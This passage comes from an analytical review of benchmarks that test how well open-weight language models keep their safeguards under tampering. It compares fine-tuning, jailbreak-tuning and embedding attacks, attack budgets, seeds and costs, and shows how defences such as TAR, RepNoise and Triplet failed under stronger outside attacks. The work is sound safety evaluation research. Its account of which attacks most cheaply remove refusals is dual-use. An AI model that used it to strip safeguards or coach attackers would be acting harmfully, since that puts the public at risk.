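After the last trial, TamperBench discards every copy that has lost more than 10% of the original model's MMLU-Pro accuracy and keeps the most harmful of the rest:

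h* = max hᵢ over all trials i with uᵢ ≥ 0.9 × u₀

Here hᵢ is the StrongREJECT score in trial i, uᵢ is the MMLU-Pro accuracy in that trial, and u₀ is the accuracy before the attack. Suppose a model starts at 0.45. The limit is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. Five invented trials show how the rule works:

| Trial | StrongREJECT | MMLU-Pro | Change in MMLU-Pro | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.46 | +2% | Yes |
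| 2 | 0.62 | 0.44 | −2% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.41 | −9% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.40 | −11% | No |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.22 | −51% | No |

The model's result for this attack is 0.78, from trial 3. The 10% is relative to the starting accuracy. If it meant 10 percentage points, the limit would be 0.35 and the result would come from trial 4 instead.

Optuna optimizes only for the StrongREJECT score, and the software applies the limit afterwards by removing the damaged copies. If trial 5 came early, Optuna might spend many of the remaining trials on similar settings that also damage the model. A search for copies that are both harmful and capable from the start might find one more harmful than trial 3's, so the reported score could be too low.

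Measurement error can also put a copy on the wrong side of the limit. In the first version of the study, Hossain and colleagues used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions to save computing. On a test of that size, the fall from 0.45 to 0.405 is about six questions. Suppose an attack does no real damage but randomly changes some answers, so that on average 14 right answers become wrong and 14 wrong ones become right. By my rough normal approximation, the copy would fall below the limit about one time in nine. An attack that does slightly too much damage can also pass by chance.

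### Why the limit on lost ability matters

With no limit, the most harmful copy of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning on harmful examples scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before fine-tuning. The questions have ten options, so guessing gives about 10%. StrongREJECT rates whether an answer is specific and convincing, but a badly damaged model can still write specific, convincing instructions that are wrong. Choosing the copy with the highest StrongREJECT score would therefore favour a model that sounds dangerous but is of little use to an attacker.

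The limit also makes the test fair to defences such as SEAM, which work by making harmful training ruin the model. If an attack removes the model's refusals but destroys its abilities, the defence has worked. Without the limit, TamperBench would count that attack as a success.

The 10% limit is arbitrary, and some attackers would accept a larger loss, so Hossain and colleagues also report results with a 20% limit and with no limit. In the invented example, these would be 0.83 and 0.91. Reporting all three results lets a developer see whether a model's apparent resistance depends on the limit.

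### The attacks

| Attack | What the attacker uses |
|---|---|
| Harmful full fine-tuning | Harmful requests with compliant answers |
| Harmful LoRA | The same kind of examples |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | The same kind of examples, machine-translated into French |
| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples with a trigger added |
| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples with a demand for a certain style |
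| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples with an instruction that conflicts with refusing |
| Benign full fine-tuning | Passages from books |
| Benign LoRA | Passages from books |
| Embedding attack | No training; a search for embeddings that bring out harmful answers |

The eight fine-tuning attacks each use 1,350 examples. The three kinds of jailbreak-tuning take theirs from the same harmful collection as the harmful LoRA attack, and also use LoRA and the same search. They differ from it mainly in the added jailbreak text, so comparing the results is a good way to find out how much that text contributes.

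The two benign attacks are harder to interpret because they represent a developer who weakens a model by accident, but Optuna still looks for the settings that make the model most harmful. A real developer would choose settings that suit the task, so the benign results are closer to the worst accident possible with this data than to a typical one. Training on passages from books is also an unusual way to adapt a chatbot, and the seven tasks in *SafeTuneBed* were more realistic in this respect.

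Hossain and colleagues ran the embedding attack only once per model, using settings that had worked well in earlier research. They did not tune it because each run takes about seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. Forty trials would have taken as much compute as 280 to 320 fine-tuning runs, roughly doubling the total, since the other eight attacks already take 320 trials per model. Because the embedding attack's results come from one attempt, while each fine-tuning result is the best of up to 40, a low score for the embedding attack is weak evidence that a model resists it.

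### Results for 21 models

Sixteen of the 21 models are ordinary releases: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, three sizes of Llama 3, and Mistral-7B, each in a base and a post-trained version. A base model is a raw text predictor, and post-training turns it into an assistant.

The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Three of these, TAR, RR and LAT, also appeared in TamperTest's ranking. The fourth, ReFAT, simulates refusal ablation during training. The fifth, Triplet, groups the model's activations for harmful prompts so that the model can't answer those prompts in detail.

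On every model, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while staying within the 10% limit. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. A tester with little computing power could reasonably start with it, but running only that attack would miss the worst result on the other seven. Kellin Pelrine, one of the TamperBench researchers, also worked on *Jailbreak-Tuning*, which is a reason for another team to repeat the comparison.

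The worst-case score is measured on the tampered model alone, so it doesn't show how much the attack changed the model. Some of the models rarely refused harmful requests even before tampering. Hossain and colleagues read ten of the untouched Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests and found no refusals. A high score for that model after tampering is therefore little evidence of how easily an attacker can remove a safeguard.

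Eight of the 21 models are base models, which have not had the post-training that normally teaches a model to refuse. All 21 are also small, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, whereas gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. The University of Waterloo's news item *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) is therefore too broad when it describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models and says that their built-in safeguards could all be defeated.

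Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, but these don't replace a full comparison at those sizes. The Safety Gap results are better evidence about larger models.

### Base and post-trained models

In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models were less harmful after tampering than the base models. In the Llama 3 family, they were more harmful. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over the malicious attacks:

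| Model | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

These scores come from a small evaluator model that testers can run on their own computers. Hossain and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score the answers using written rules, and found the same pattern but higher scores. The Qwen3 8B base model, for example, got 0.84 from GPT-4o-mini and 0.72 from the small evaluator. That difference is larger than most differences in the table, so scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

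The direction is consistent within each family, but the differences at 8B are small. To explain them, the researchers looked at the three ratings behind the GPT-4o-mini score. An answer gets 1 if it refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and 1 to 5 each for how specific and how convincing it is. StrongREJECT combines them like this:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

The tampered Qwen3 8B base model refused 10% of the time and averaged 4.80 for specificity and 4.72 for convincingness. Putting these averages into the formula gives 0.90 × 7.52 / 8 ≈ 0.85, close to the reported 0.84.

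For Llama 3, post-training mainly improved the answers models gave after tampering. The two 8B versions both refused 10% of the time, but the post-trained version's answers were very slightly more specific and convincing. The difference was much clearer at 1B, where the post-trained model scored 4.71 for specificity and the base model scored 4.33. The post-trained 1B model also refused less often, 12% of the time compared with 20%. Learning to follow instructions apparently made it better at following harmful ones once tampering had reduced its refusals.

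Post-training protected Qwen3 4B more. After tampering, the post-trained model refused 15% of the time and the base model 9%, and the post-trained model's answers were somewhat less specific and convincing. At 8B the refusal rates were almost the same, 11% and 10%, so most of the small remaining advantage came from poorer answers. These results don't show that one company's post-training resists tampering in general.

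The researchers also sorted ten answers by hand for each of several models, before and after a LoRA attack. Before the attack, the Llama 3 1B base model continued the user's text instead of answering it in nine of ten cases. Afterward, it gave some kind of reply in eight. Its low harmfulness before tampering therefore came mostly from not behaving like an assistant, and the attack taught it to reply. Ten answers are too few to estimate rates, but they show that a low harmfulness score need not come from a safeguard.

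#### Why small models can look resistant

The same ratings explain why some small models seem to resist tampering. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the Qwen3 0.6B base model averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks and the 8B base model 0.84. The small model refused only slightly more often, 12% of the time compared with 10%. If it had refused as rarely as the larger one, its score would have been about 0.78:

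0.76 × 0.90 / 0.88 ≈ 0.78

Refusals therefore account for about 0.02 of the 0.08 difference. The rest comes from the small model's answers, which were less specific and less convincing even though it complied almost as readily.

The limit on lost ability doesn't correct for this, because it compares each tampered model only with the same model before tampering. Someone choosing between two models should look at refusal rates as well as the overall score.

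### TAR and Triplet

TAR had the lowest average of the five defended models that the researchers single out. Its score after malicious attacks was 0.41 on the small evaluator, compared with 0.76 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It refused 38% of the time, compared with 10%. The extra refusals would lower a score of 0.76 to roughly 0.52, so about a third of TAR's advantage seems to come from poorer answers. (This is only a rough estimate, since the refusal rates and the scores come from different evaluators.)

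TAR also did badly before any attack, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro while the other four defended models scored at least 40%. In TamperTest, unreadable answers seemed the most likely explanation for TAR's very low scores, and Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem in TamperBench. TAR failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, often writing out one of the options instead. When a language model graded the answers and allowed for this, TAR's accuracy rose to 24%. Formatting explains about 6 of the 22 or more points between TAR and the others, so most of the gap reflects a real loss of ability.

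A starting accuracy of 18% also makes the 10% limit very strict. TAR can lose only 1.8 points, or two to three questions out of 140, before TamperBench discards the attack. Some attacks that removed TAR's refusals may have exceeded the limit by chance, which would make TAR's average look better than it should.

Triplet kept its general ability but averaged 0.70, slightly below the undefended model. After malicious attacks, Triplet, ReFAT, RR and LAT refused between 9% and 13% of the time, about as rarely as the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues had called Triplet a leading defence in their first version, which used weaker attacks.

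### Seven defences at default settings

The TAR and Triplet models above use weights that the developers of those defences released. TamperBench also includes code for seven defences, so testers can apply them to other models. Hossain and colleagues used this code at its default settings to make a separate set of 21 defended models.

Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, badly damaged the Llama 3 8B models, cutting MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 40% to about 8%, slightly worse than guessing. TamperBench's limit on lost ability doesn't account for this damage, because it is measured from the defended model's score. A model that starts at 8% stays within the limit as long as it scores above 7.2%, and at that level the test no longer measures ability.

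CTRL rewrites training data into text that is more predictable to the model, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. Models trained this way kept repeating an answer from the examples in the MMLU-Pro prompt, and removing the examples didn't help. The TamperBench researchers then fine-tuned a model on the same data without CTRL's rewriting and saw the same behaviour, so the data or the training settings are a more likely cause than the rewriting. They had already cut training from the original paper's 50 passes through the data to 5, because 50 made the model forget too much.

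T-Vaccine trains safety-related layers while disturbing the model's embeddings. The defended model often copied the examples in the prompt or stopped before giving an answer. Without examples, it scored 7%, refusing too many questions and getting others wrong.

The measures in the original papers could easily miss this kind of damage. The model defended with CTRL stayed about as helpful as before on CTRL's own helpfulness scale. T-Vaccine's developers measured how well a model did a customer's task after the customer had fine-tuned it, and may not have meant the model to be useful before then.

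#### Checking the code

A defence can do badly because the method is weak or because someone has implemented it incorrectly. Hossain and colleagues therefore checked each implementation, usually with a small experiment based on the original paper:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Reduces what a step of harmful fine-tuning can achieve | StrongREJECT after a LoRA attack fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
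| CRL | Groups activations for harmful prompts together | Success of a GCG prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data to be more predictable | StrongREJECT after a LoRA attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 |
| RSN-Tune | Trains neurons that respond to harmful requests and that general tasks don't need | No improvement found |
| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers, so that harmful training damages the model | Partly matched the original results |
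| T-Vaccine | Trains chosen layers under disturbance | 7% harmful answers, compared with 15% in the original paper |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | Average StrongREJECT fell from 0.760 to 0.717 |

RSN-Tune is the only defence whose benefit TamperBench could not confirm. It is supposed to preserve refusals during benign fine-tuning, but neither TamperBench's implementation nor the original code made a measurable difference. The fault may therefore lie in the method or the test rather than in the new implementation.

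SDD withstood fine-tuning on 10 examples, and training on 50 or 100 examples reduced the model's general ability, as SDD's design intends, but the exact numbers differed from those in the original paper. The researchers had also raised the learning rate to 40 times the published value, because the published value had little effect. "Default settings" here means TamperBench's defaults, which are not always those a defence's developers recommended.

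Passing a check shows little more than that the code does something useful. The undefended model in the Booster test scored only 0.18 after the attack, so the attack was weak compared with those in the main study. CRL, the method behind Triplet, was designed to resist attacks through prompts and embeddings, so the researchers checked it with a prompt attack. That check gives no evidence about whether it resists fine-tuning. TAR's improvement was a modest 0.043, even on the attacks from its own paper.

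Default settings also put the defences at a disadvantage, because each fine-tuning attack gets 40 attempts to find settings that suit the model, while the defence gets one. The researchers tuned some defences separately, so these results alone don't show the best each method can do.

### How well two scores stand in for many

TamperBench can run 13 evaluations, but its main comparison uses StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro. To see how much this leaves out, Hossain and colleagues applied eight attacks to each of six models and measured how the scores changed in these 48 cases. They compared the measures using rank correlations, which depend only on how each measure orders the cases.

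| Changes compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro and five other ability tests | 0.46 to 0.69 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) and written conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.92 |
| StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench | 0.71 |
| StrongREJECT and the Safety Gap requests | 0.66 |
| StrongREJECT and Policy-Eval | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT | −0.39 |

The correlation of −0.39 supports reporting safety and ability separately, since neither score can replace the other. TamperBench describes the two kinds of change as largely independent, though the figure suggests a modest trade-off, in which attacks that make a model more harmful also tend to reduce its ability more. A correlation this far from zero would be unlikely to arise by chance in 48 independent cases, but these cases share models and attacks, so they are not independent.

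A drop in MMLU-Pro is a reasonable warning sign of broad damage. The score fell by at least 10% in 28 of the 48 cases, and in at least 79% of those, so did scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests. MMLU-Pro is a poorer guide to the abilities that matter most for misuse. Its changes were unrelated to changes on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, and WMDP scores usually moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro but by less. TamperBench could therefore discard an attack for damaging general ability even though the model had kept most of its dangerous knowledge and might still be useful to an attacker interested only in biology.

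StrongREJECT covers many kinds of harmful request, while the Safety Gap requests concern biological, chemical and cyber attacks. With a correlation of 0.66, a case can still rank low on one and high on the other. StrongREJECT also doesn't measure whether a defence makes the model refuse harmless questions. TamperBench includes a separate test for that, XSTest, which would be worth running on any defence that seems to work.

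Testers can run the extra evaluations on saved copies of a model without repeating the attack. For a model that might help with biological weapons, it would make sense to run WMDP and the Safety Gap requests on the most harmful copies before applying the MMLU-Pro limit, because the limit may remove the copies most useful to an attacker.

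## How much effort the tests let an attacker spend

A tampering test measures a model's resistance to an attack only up to the budget it gives the attacker, meaning the training steps, data, computing and search for settings it allows. The two versions of TamperBench attack 21 models in the same nine ways, but their results for a leading defence conflict. The later version gives the attacker more harmful examples and longer training runs.

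Let H(b) be the highest harmfulness an attacker can reach with budget b. A larger budget allows everything a smaller one does, so

H(b₁) ≤ H(b₂) whenever b₁ ≤ b₂

A low score on a small budget does not limit what an attacker could achieve with a larger one. Even if further training damages the model, the attacker can save copies along the way and keep the most harmful one.

### The parts of a budget

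The number of training steps is easy to confuse with the amount of training data. An attacker can train for 1,000 steps on the same 64 examples, which may be plenty to remove refusals but can teach the model only what those examples contain. Training for the same number of steps on fresh text can teach it much more.

Search means trying different settings and keeping the best result. If a fraction q of the possible settings work well, the chance that n random attempts include at least one of them is

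P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 87% in forty. TamperBench's search program uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, so it should do better than random attempts.

Repeating an attack with the same settings but a different random seed can also help. The seed is a number that controls the random parts of fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. If an attack breaks a defence with one seed in five, a single run will fail 80% of the time, and five runs will all fail 33% of the time.

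The table compares the fine-tuning budgets of the main tests.

| Test | Training allowed per attack | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Mostly 1 to 16 steps, at most 50 | Nine preset runs |
| SafeTuneBed | A customer's data, up to 30% harmful | One fixed group per task |
| Safety Gap Toolkit | 51 harmful examples, or 50 or 1,000 harmless ones | One reported result per training set |
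| TamperTest | 500 steps | Four training texts, with a second batch size checked on one model |
| TamperBench, first version | 64 to 5,000 examples, at most 300 of them harmful | 40 trials per attack |
| TamperBench, KDD version | 1,350 examples, up to 1,024 steps | 40 trials per attack |

TamperBench searches the most, and its KDD version also allows the longest runs. At 16 examples per step, 1,024 steps process 16,384 examples, or about twelve passes through the 1,350 examples. The published settings also list a single pass, which would end every run after 85 steps. When the two settings conflict, training software of this kind normally follows the step count, so the longer runs probably took place, but the logs are worth checking.

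Even a search of this size is cheap. In the first version, Hossain and colleagues estimated that one embedding attack took about 3 hours on an A100, a graphics processor for AI work, and that a 40-trial fine-tuning search took about as long, or about 4.5 minutes per trial. In the KDD version, the embedding attack takes seven to eight times as long as a fine-tuning attack. If the embedding attack still takes 3 hours, as its unchanged settings suggest, a fine-tuning trial now takes about 24 minutes, and all 320 trials for one model take around 130 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $260.

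### How outside tests overturned two claims

Two 2024 papers reported defences that could withstand substantial fine-tuning. The RepNoise paper found that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps and tested the defence with 28 attacks, most of them fine-tuning with different settings.

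Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated these tests with modest changes. For RepNoise, they first used the developers' model, code, data, settings and scoring. The original code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times with different seeds.

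Changing the random seed alone made both defences fail in some runs. Qi and colleagues also tried a different implementation of the training code, slightly different fine-tuning settings and a small change to the format of the test prompts. Any of these could change the results drastically, and some results contradicted the original claims.

The attacks on TAR needed no more fine-tuning steps than its developers had claimed it could withstand. Qi and colleagues list six configurations of 1,000 steps each, a fifth of the claimed 5,000. Four came from the original TAR study. The two new ones both changed how the step size varied during training, and one also used different text. Qi and colleagues tested the version of the model that TAR's developers asked them to use and, like the original study, considered only fine-tuning. The original study's 28 attacks explored many settings, but evidently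 not thoroughly enough.

RepNoise's developers had already found some of these weaknesses. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) describes a stronger attack that defeated the defence, with a harmfulness score of 0.74 out of 1. It also reports that the results depended heavily on the seed. At the same step size, the defence survived three passes through the training data with one seed but failed in the first pass with another. The developers acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation. Because of it, they left averages over several seeds out of the main results, so those results don't show how much the outcome depends on the seed.

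*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how results from a single seed can mislead. It compares RepNoise with another defence, BECON, under two attacks with different training settings. The table gives the harmfulness scores after each attack, where lower is better.

| Attack and defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack, RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 44.35 |
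| First attack, BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 27.47 |
| Second attack, RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 46.21 |
| Second attack, BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 34.33 |

RepNoise looks much better with the first seed and worse with the other two. Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem, because the averages in the second attack are almost equal, but an attacker who ran all three seeds and kept the best result would reach 46 against RepNoise and 34 against BECON. Three seeds are also too few to find the worst case reliably.

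Qi and colleagues studied only two defences, and tested only the version of TAR meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They accept that such methods may make attacks take more effort and that later versions may work better. They mainly object that the claims were too broad for the tests behind them. The conclusion of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* does call TAR robust only "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". That qualification is accurate but easy to miss.

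#### From thousands of steps to several hundred

Casper and colleagues found the same pattern in the wider literature, where defenses were claimed to withstand training on thousands of examples but lasted several hundred steps under outside attack. Hossain and colleagues cite this comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, close to the 10,000 in the RepNoise claim.

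The difference is easier to judge for TAR because its claim was stated in steps. Several hundred steps would be roughly a tenth of the 5,000 claimed. Outside testers may do better partly because they have no stake in the defence, and partly because they test after the developers and can concentrate on whatever the developers left out. Any attacker who downloads the model can also concentrate on those gaps.

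### What happens when the attacker keeps training

While Qi and colleagues changed several details of the attack, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, mainly changed its length. They first compared how fifteen defences work and concluded that each prepares the model for a limited attacker. Some defences train the model to withstand disturbances up to a certain size, some train it against a short simulated attack, some disrupt its activations on harmful text, and the rest link harmful and general abilities so that strengthening the harmful ones damages the general ones.

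The developer has to prepare the defence before releasing the weights. An attacker can then keep training the model until it has moved beyond the disturbances or simulated attacks that the developer prepared for. The developer could prepare for a longer attack, but the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the finished model, so they can always train for longer.

This argument makes erosion plausible but doesn't prove that it must happen. A defence might work well beyond the conditions its developers trained it for, or the attacker might ruin the model before making it harmful. Zloczower and colleagues therefore tested six of the defences on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using three step sizes, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and they measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each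 run.

In all 72 cases, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B with the largest step size, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's score, so the defences had almost no effect left.

"More harmful than at release" is an easy standard to meet, since a rise of 0.01 would count. The average rise and the comparison with undefended Llama are stronger evidence. One exception was VAA, a defence that trains the model to keep refusing when its weights are disturbed, which kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B at every measurement. Other exceptions were several runs in which harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, which is what some of the defences are meant to achieve.

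The researchers also built the defended models themselves. For four defences, they searched for settings that balanced safety and ability, but for Booster and CTRAP they used the final result of the training run. They adapted one of the six from a method designed to remove biology knowledge, so its failure to preserve refusals is weak evidence of how well the original method removes that knowledge.

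The study kept the attacker's training data and objective the same throughout and did not tailor the attack to any particular defence. A real attacker could combine longer training with the changes Qi and colleagues made, so the study probably understates what an attacker could achieve.

### TamperBench before and after stronger attacks

The first version of TamperBench, from February 2026, mostly used the same amount of data for each attack as the study that introduced it. For the KDD version, Hossain and colleagues gave every fine-tuning attack the same amount of data, which was usually more than before.

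| Attack | Examples in first version | Examples in KDD version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful full fine-tuning and LoRA | 64 harmful | 1,350 harmful |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 300 harmful | 1,350 harmful |
| Jailbreak-tuning, three kinds | 5,000, of which 100 harmful | 1,350 harmful |
| Benign full fine-tuning and LoRA | 128 harmless | 1,350 harmless |

The jailbreak-tuning attacks in the KDD version use fewer examples in total than those in the first version, but 13.5 times as many harmful ones. The first version limited harmful examples to 2% of the data to evade screening on fine-tuning services, which attackers who hold the weights don't face. The KDD version also allows longer training, and its two harmful fine-tuning attacks take their examples from a different collection.

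#### What happened to Triplet

In the first version, Hossain and colleagues described Triplet as a leading defence, and the abstract they presented at ICLR 2026 said it was often the most robust. Under malicious attacks, its average StrongREJECT score was 0.25 below that of the undefended model. In the KDD version, Triplet has an advantage of only 0.06 on the small evaluator. The two versions may have used different evaluators for their main results, which could account for part of the change.

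Two of the February results already suggested that Triplet was vulnerable. Its score under the worst attack was just 0.01 below the undefended model's, so at least one of the weaker attacks had defeated it. Its harmfulness also rose noticeably when the researchers allowed attacks to reduce the model's general ability by 20% instead of 10%. A developer worried about determined attackers should have given more weight to the score under the worst attack than to the average score.

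The average is still a rough measure of the effort an attacker needs. If most attacks fail, an attacker may have to try several before finding one that works. Triplet seems to have increased that effort when the attacks used 64 to 300 harmful examples, but it increased it much less when they used 1,350. Because the researchers changed the amount of data, its source and the length of training together, the results don't show which change mattered most.

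A smaller experiment separated some of these factors by comparing three versions of the LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 70 trials each. With 64 harmful examples, the best StrongREJECT scores were around 0.63, and letting the search choose among more training algorithms didn't improve them. Increasing the number of examples to 3,000 raised the best scores to around 0.7, while the model's general ability stayed similar. The original 64-example test had therefore underestimated the attack on this model.

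#### Defences tuned against a weakened attack

In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues made 30 attempts, instead of the usual one, to find good settings for each of two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. They first weakened the attack and found its most effective settings against an undefended model. They then searched for the defence settings that left the model least harmful after that attack.

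The tuned defences helped against the weakened attack but failed against the full-strength one. Since they had some effect against the weakened attack, broken code or poor default settings can't fully explain the failure.

The weakened test also favoured the defences because the researchers had chosen the attack settings on the undefended model. The attacker couldn't adapt to the defence, while the defence had 30 chances to adapt to the attack. A defence can pass such a test by resisting one group of settings and remain vulnerable to others that take just as little training. To separate the effect of limited training from the effect of tuning, the researchers could repeat the search for attack settings on the defended model without increasing the amount of training.

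### Two tests with larger budgets

*Deep Ignorance* tested one tampering route much more deeply than any of the toolkits did. Its filtered models withstood training on 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps, or 30,000 tokens per step. In the eleven-attack study, a single-step run with close to that many tokens worked against most of the unlearning methods, so the filtered models withstood about 10,000 times as much training.

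TamperBench's largest budget would not reach that level. Its longest runs process at most about 34 million tokens (1,024 steps, 16 examples per step and up to 2,048 tokens per example), about a ninth as many, and most of those are repeats. This matters less for testing refusals, which an attacker can remove with little data. But a tester would have to add much more text to find out whether a model really lacks dangerous knowledge.

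However, the people who built the filtered models also ran the 10,000-step test, as with RepNoise and TAR. Two of them, Casper and O'Brien, wrote about the gap between developers' claims and outside results, so they knew the risk. An independent team could still judge better whether different text or settings could restore the knowledge sooner. The token counts in *DETER* offer one way to make such comparisons.

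A large budget for fine-tuning also doesn't protect against cheaper routes, such as the training-free tampering in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*. An attacker needs only one route to work, so the cost of defeating a safeguard is the cost of the cheapest successful route:

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, c_k)

If fine-tuning costs $10,000 and steering costs $10, extra resistance to fine-tuning makes no difference to an attacker who can get what they want by steering.

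#### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, also concentrated on fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) examines how dangerous such a model could become in the hands of a capable attacker, rather than whether its refusals survive, since OpenAI could assume that an attacker would remove them. The adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach OpenAI's thresholds for high capability.

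A negative result from OpenAI is stronger evidence than one from a 16-step attack. The company knows how it trained the model, employs fine-tuning specialists and has more computing power than almost any attacker. If it made a serious effort and failed to produce a highly dangerous model, most attackers would probably fail with the same methods. But the result depends on the company's own thresholds and on 2025 techniques, and attackers can apply better techniques to the same weights years later.

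Few developers have published anything comparable. In July 2025, shortly before the gpt-oss study, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that open-weight developers were comprehensively testing their models with the safeguards removed. They note that Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Casper and colleagues later described gpt-oss as the only exception they knew of among frontier open-weight models. Other developers may run such tests privately, but then outsiders can't judge how much effort went into them.

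### For and against testing with a weak attacker

A test with a small budget can be fair if its limits are clear. Qi and colleagues give the example of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A developer could similarly say that a model keeps its refusals through 200 steps of fine-tuning on a certain kind of data.

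Weak attacks also help researchers compare defences. If a full-strength attack raises every model's harmfulness to about 0.8, researchers can't tell from the scores whether one defence lasted ten times as long as another. For accidental tampering, a low-effort test is more realistic, because a company adapting a model for customer service won't try 40 combinations of settings to find the most harmful result.

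The comparison with safes is a poor one when the threat is deliberate misuse. A safe only has to hold until a guard or the police arrive, but nobody interrupts an attacker fine-tuning a downloaded model at home. A burglar also has to open each safe separately, whereas one person who removes a model's safeguards can publish the result for everyone else. A defence that stops 99% of attackers may therefore still fail to keep the harmful version out of circulation.

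Computing costs don't justify assuming a small attack budget either. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from earlier work on attacking machine-learning systems that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Hundreds of TamperBench trials on an 8-billion-weight model cost an estimated few hundred dollars at most. Much larger models would cost more, and collecting specialised data could be an obstacle, so a tester who assumes a small budget should say which of these is supposed to limit the attacker.

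I think the arguments for testing against weak attackers are good when the tests are for research on defences or for accidental tampering. They are much weaker when a developer is deciding whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if someone turns out to be able to put in more effort than the tests allowed.

Testers can check whether a budget is large enough by increasing it. The same earlier work recommends plotting an attack's success against the number of iterations and confirming that doubling them doesn't improve it further. Zloczower and colleagues applied this idea by measuring their models 21 times during training. For TamperBench, a tester could double the examples, steps and trials one at a time and see whether the most harmful result changes. The LoRA attack with 64 examples would probably have failed this check, because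 it improved so much with 3,000. If the result did level off, that would be reassuring only for that attack method and that kind of data. TAR's record also suggests repeating the check with several seeds.

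## Which threats each toolkit covers and which none covers

An attacker needs only the easiest method that works, so a toolkit that leaves out that method will make a model look safer than it is. Che and colleagues' attacks, the Safety Gap Toolkit, TamperTest and TamperBench all include full fine-tuning, but none includes reinforcement learning, merging or quantisation. *AdversariaLLM*, the toolbox for jailbreak research, also belongs in the comparison because one of its twelve attacks searches for embeddings, which counts as tampering.

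### Coverage route by route

The table numbers the routes as in the earlier list. It is based on the published papers, and "yes" means that a paper includes the route among its attacks. Entries can change as people add code to the toolkits, and Hossain and colleagues refer users to TamperBench's repository for the current list.

| Route | Che and colleagues | Safety Gap | TamperTest | TamperBench | AdversariaLLM |
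|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| 2. LoRA | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| 3. Benign fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| 4. Jailbreak-tuning | – | Suggested | – | Yes | – |
| 5. Fine-tuning in another language | – | – | – | French only | – |
| 6. Reinforcement learning | – | – | – | – | – |
| 7. Continued pretraining | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| 8. Refusal ablation | – | Yes | – | Claimed | Data only |
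| 9. Pruning | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| 10. Quantisation | – | – | – | – | – |
| 11. Merging | – | – | – | – | – |
| 12. Model editing | – | – | – | – | – |
| 13. Optimised embeddings | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| 14. Latent perturbation | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| 15. Activation steering | – | – | – | – | – |
| A. Malicious system prompt | – | – | – | – | – |
| B. Prefilled answer | – | – | – | – | – |

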